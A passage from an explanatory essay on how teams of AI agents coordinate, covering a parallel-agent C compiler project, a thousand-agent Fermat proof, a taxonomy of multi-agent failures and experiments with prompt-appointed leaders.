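A month later, Anthropic published a case with no coordinating agent. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a *compiler*, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. But it relied on an existing compiler, GCC, for one step of starting Linux on some processors, and the programs it produced ran slowly.

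These agents used locks too, but with much less trouble. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file named after the task to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository's software forced the second to choose another. An agent that held on to a task blocked only that task, whereas Cursor's agents seem to have queued for one shared file.

The tests probably mattered more. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. The Linux kernel was a single huge test, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

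To give each agent a different bug, a supervisor would have needed to know where the other bugs were. Carlini instead used GCC to find them. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve a file in that selection. Each agent could now work on different files and find different bugs. The test gave the agents the information they needed to divide the work, without assigning tasks to them.

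Carlini took on part of a coordinator's role by building the tests and giving some agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or improving speed. Near the end, new features kept breaking parts that already worked, so Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes. The tests reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### A thousand agents on one proof

Anthropic's largest reported agent team reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) compares the new run with the company's first version, from September 2026.

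| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Direction | A human researcher | The lead agent |
| Shared record | A graph of statements still to prove | A general database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | A third as many |

In early attempts at the September proof, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this. Its graph linked each statement to the smaller ones agents had split it into, so any agent could look up which ones were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, which kept agents from editing the same text.

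The November team worked without the platform or the researcher. Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. An automatic grader checked the proofs they submitted.

This team had a hierarchy, a shared database and a nearly perfect proof checker, so its success doesn't show which of them it needed. The lead can't have supervised the helpers closely, because spending one minute on each helper's work would have taken more than 16 hours, over half of the run. The database and the proof checker probably did much of what a human manager would do through meetings and reviews.

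The two runs are also not a fair comparison between a human and an agent in charge. The November team used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with the definitions it needed and 47 lemmas already proved in September. Much of the planning was therefore done before the lead began. The team's success still shows that one agent can nominally lead 999 others without the team falling apart, at least on a task that divides into pieces a computer can check.

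### Sorting the failures

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published a taxonomy that sorts 14 kinds of failure in teams of language-model agents into three classes. *Specification* failures come from how the designer set up the task and the roles, *misalignment between agents* arises as they work together, and *verification* failures happen when nobody catches a mistake. The 17-fold error figure that people sometimes credit to Cemri and colleagues comes from Kim and colleagues, who used the taxonomy as a starting point for their own analysis. The table applies the three classes to failures from the experiments and field reports.

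| What went wrong | Class | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft teams split up a task that one agent could do in three steps | Specification | Using a single agent |
| Cursor's equal agents avoided hard tasks | Specification | Planners that create tasks |
| Sixteen agents all fixed the same bug in the kernel | Misalignment | A test that pointed agents to different files |
| Agents lost track of the Fermat proof | Misalignment | A shared graph of open statements |
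| New features broke the compiler | Verification | Automatic tests of every change |
| Independent agents' mistakes went into the joint answer | Verification | Review by peers or a coordinator |

A planner with some authority helped in only one of these six cases. Shared information resolved both cases of misalignment, and checking reduced both verification failures. Six cases are too few for a general rule, and some could be classified differently. Cursor's timid agents, for example, might count as misaligned rather than badly specified. Still, the table is a reason not to treat every failure as a lack of leadership.

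Idea basins don't fit easily into any of the classes. The agents may follow their instructions, work together smoothly and check one another's steps, but still all pursue the wrong idea, as the group in the evacuation problem did when it settled on what everyone already knew.

### Appointing a leader in the prompt

A more direct test keeps the agents, tools and shared record the same and changes only whether someone is in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes close to this. In its experiments, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Every group had a shared code repository and a message forum. Some groups' prompts gave only a general instruction to collaborate, some assigned set roles such as programmer or play tester, and some made one agent chief executive. According to ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*,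 which summarizes the experiments, the choice of prompt made very little difference to the outcome.

This suggests that agents need more than a leader, but a title in a prompt gives an agent few of a coordinator's powers. A chief executive that can't reject a change to the code, or stop another agent from starting a task, depends on the others to follow its suggestions. In DESBench's simulated factory, by contrast, the software enforced each agent's powers, and changing those powers had large effects.

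Agents may cooperate poorly even when they have every reason to cooperate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when working in pairs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping others and were explicitly told to do so, and found that a model's capability did not predict how well it cooperated. A leader drawn from the same models may share these weaknesses, so putting a more capable model in charge does not guarantee a better team.
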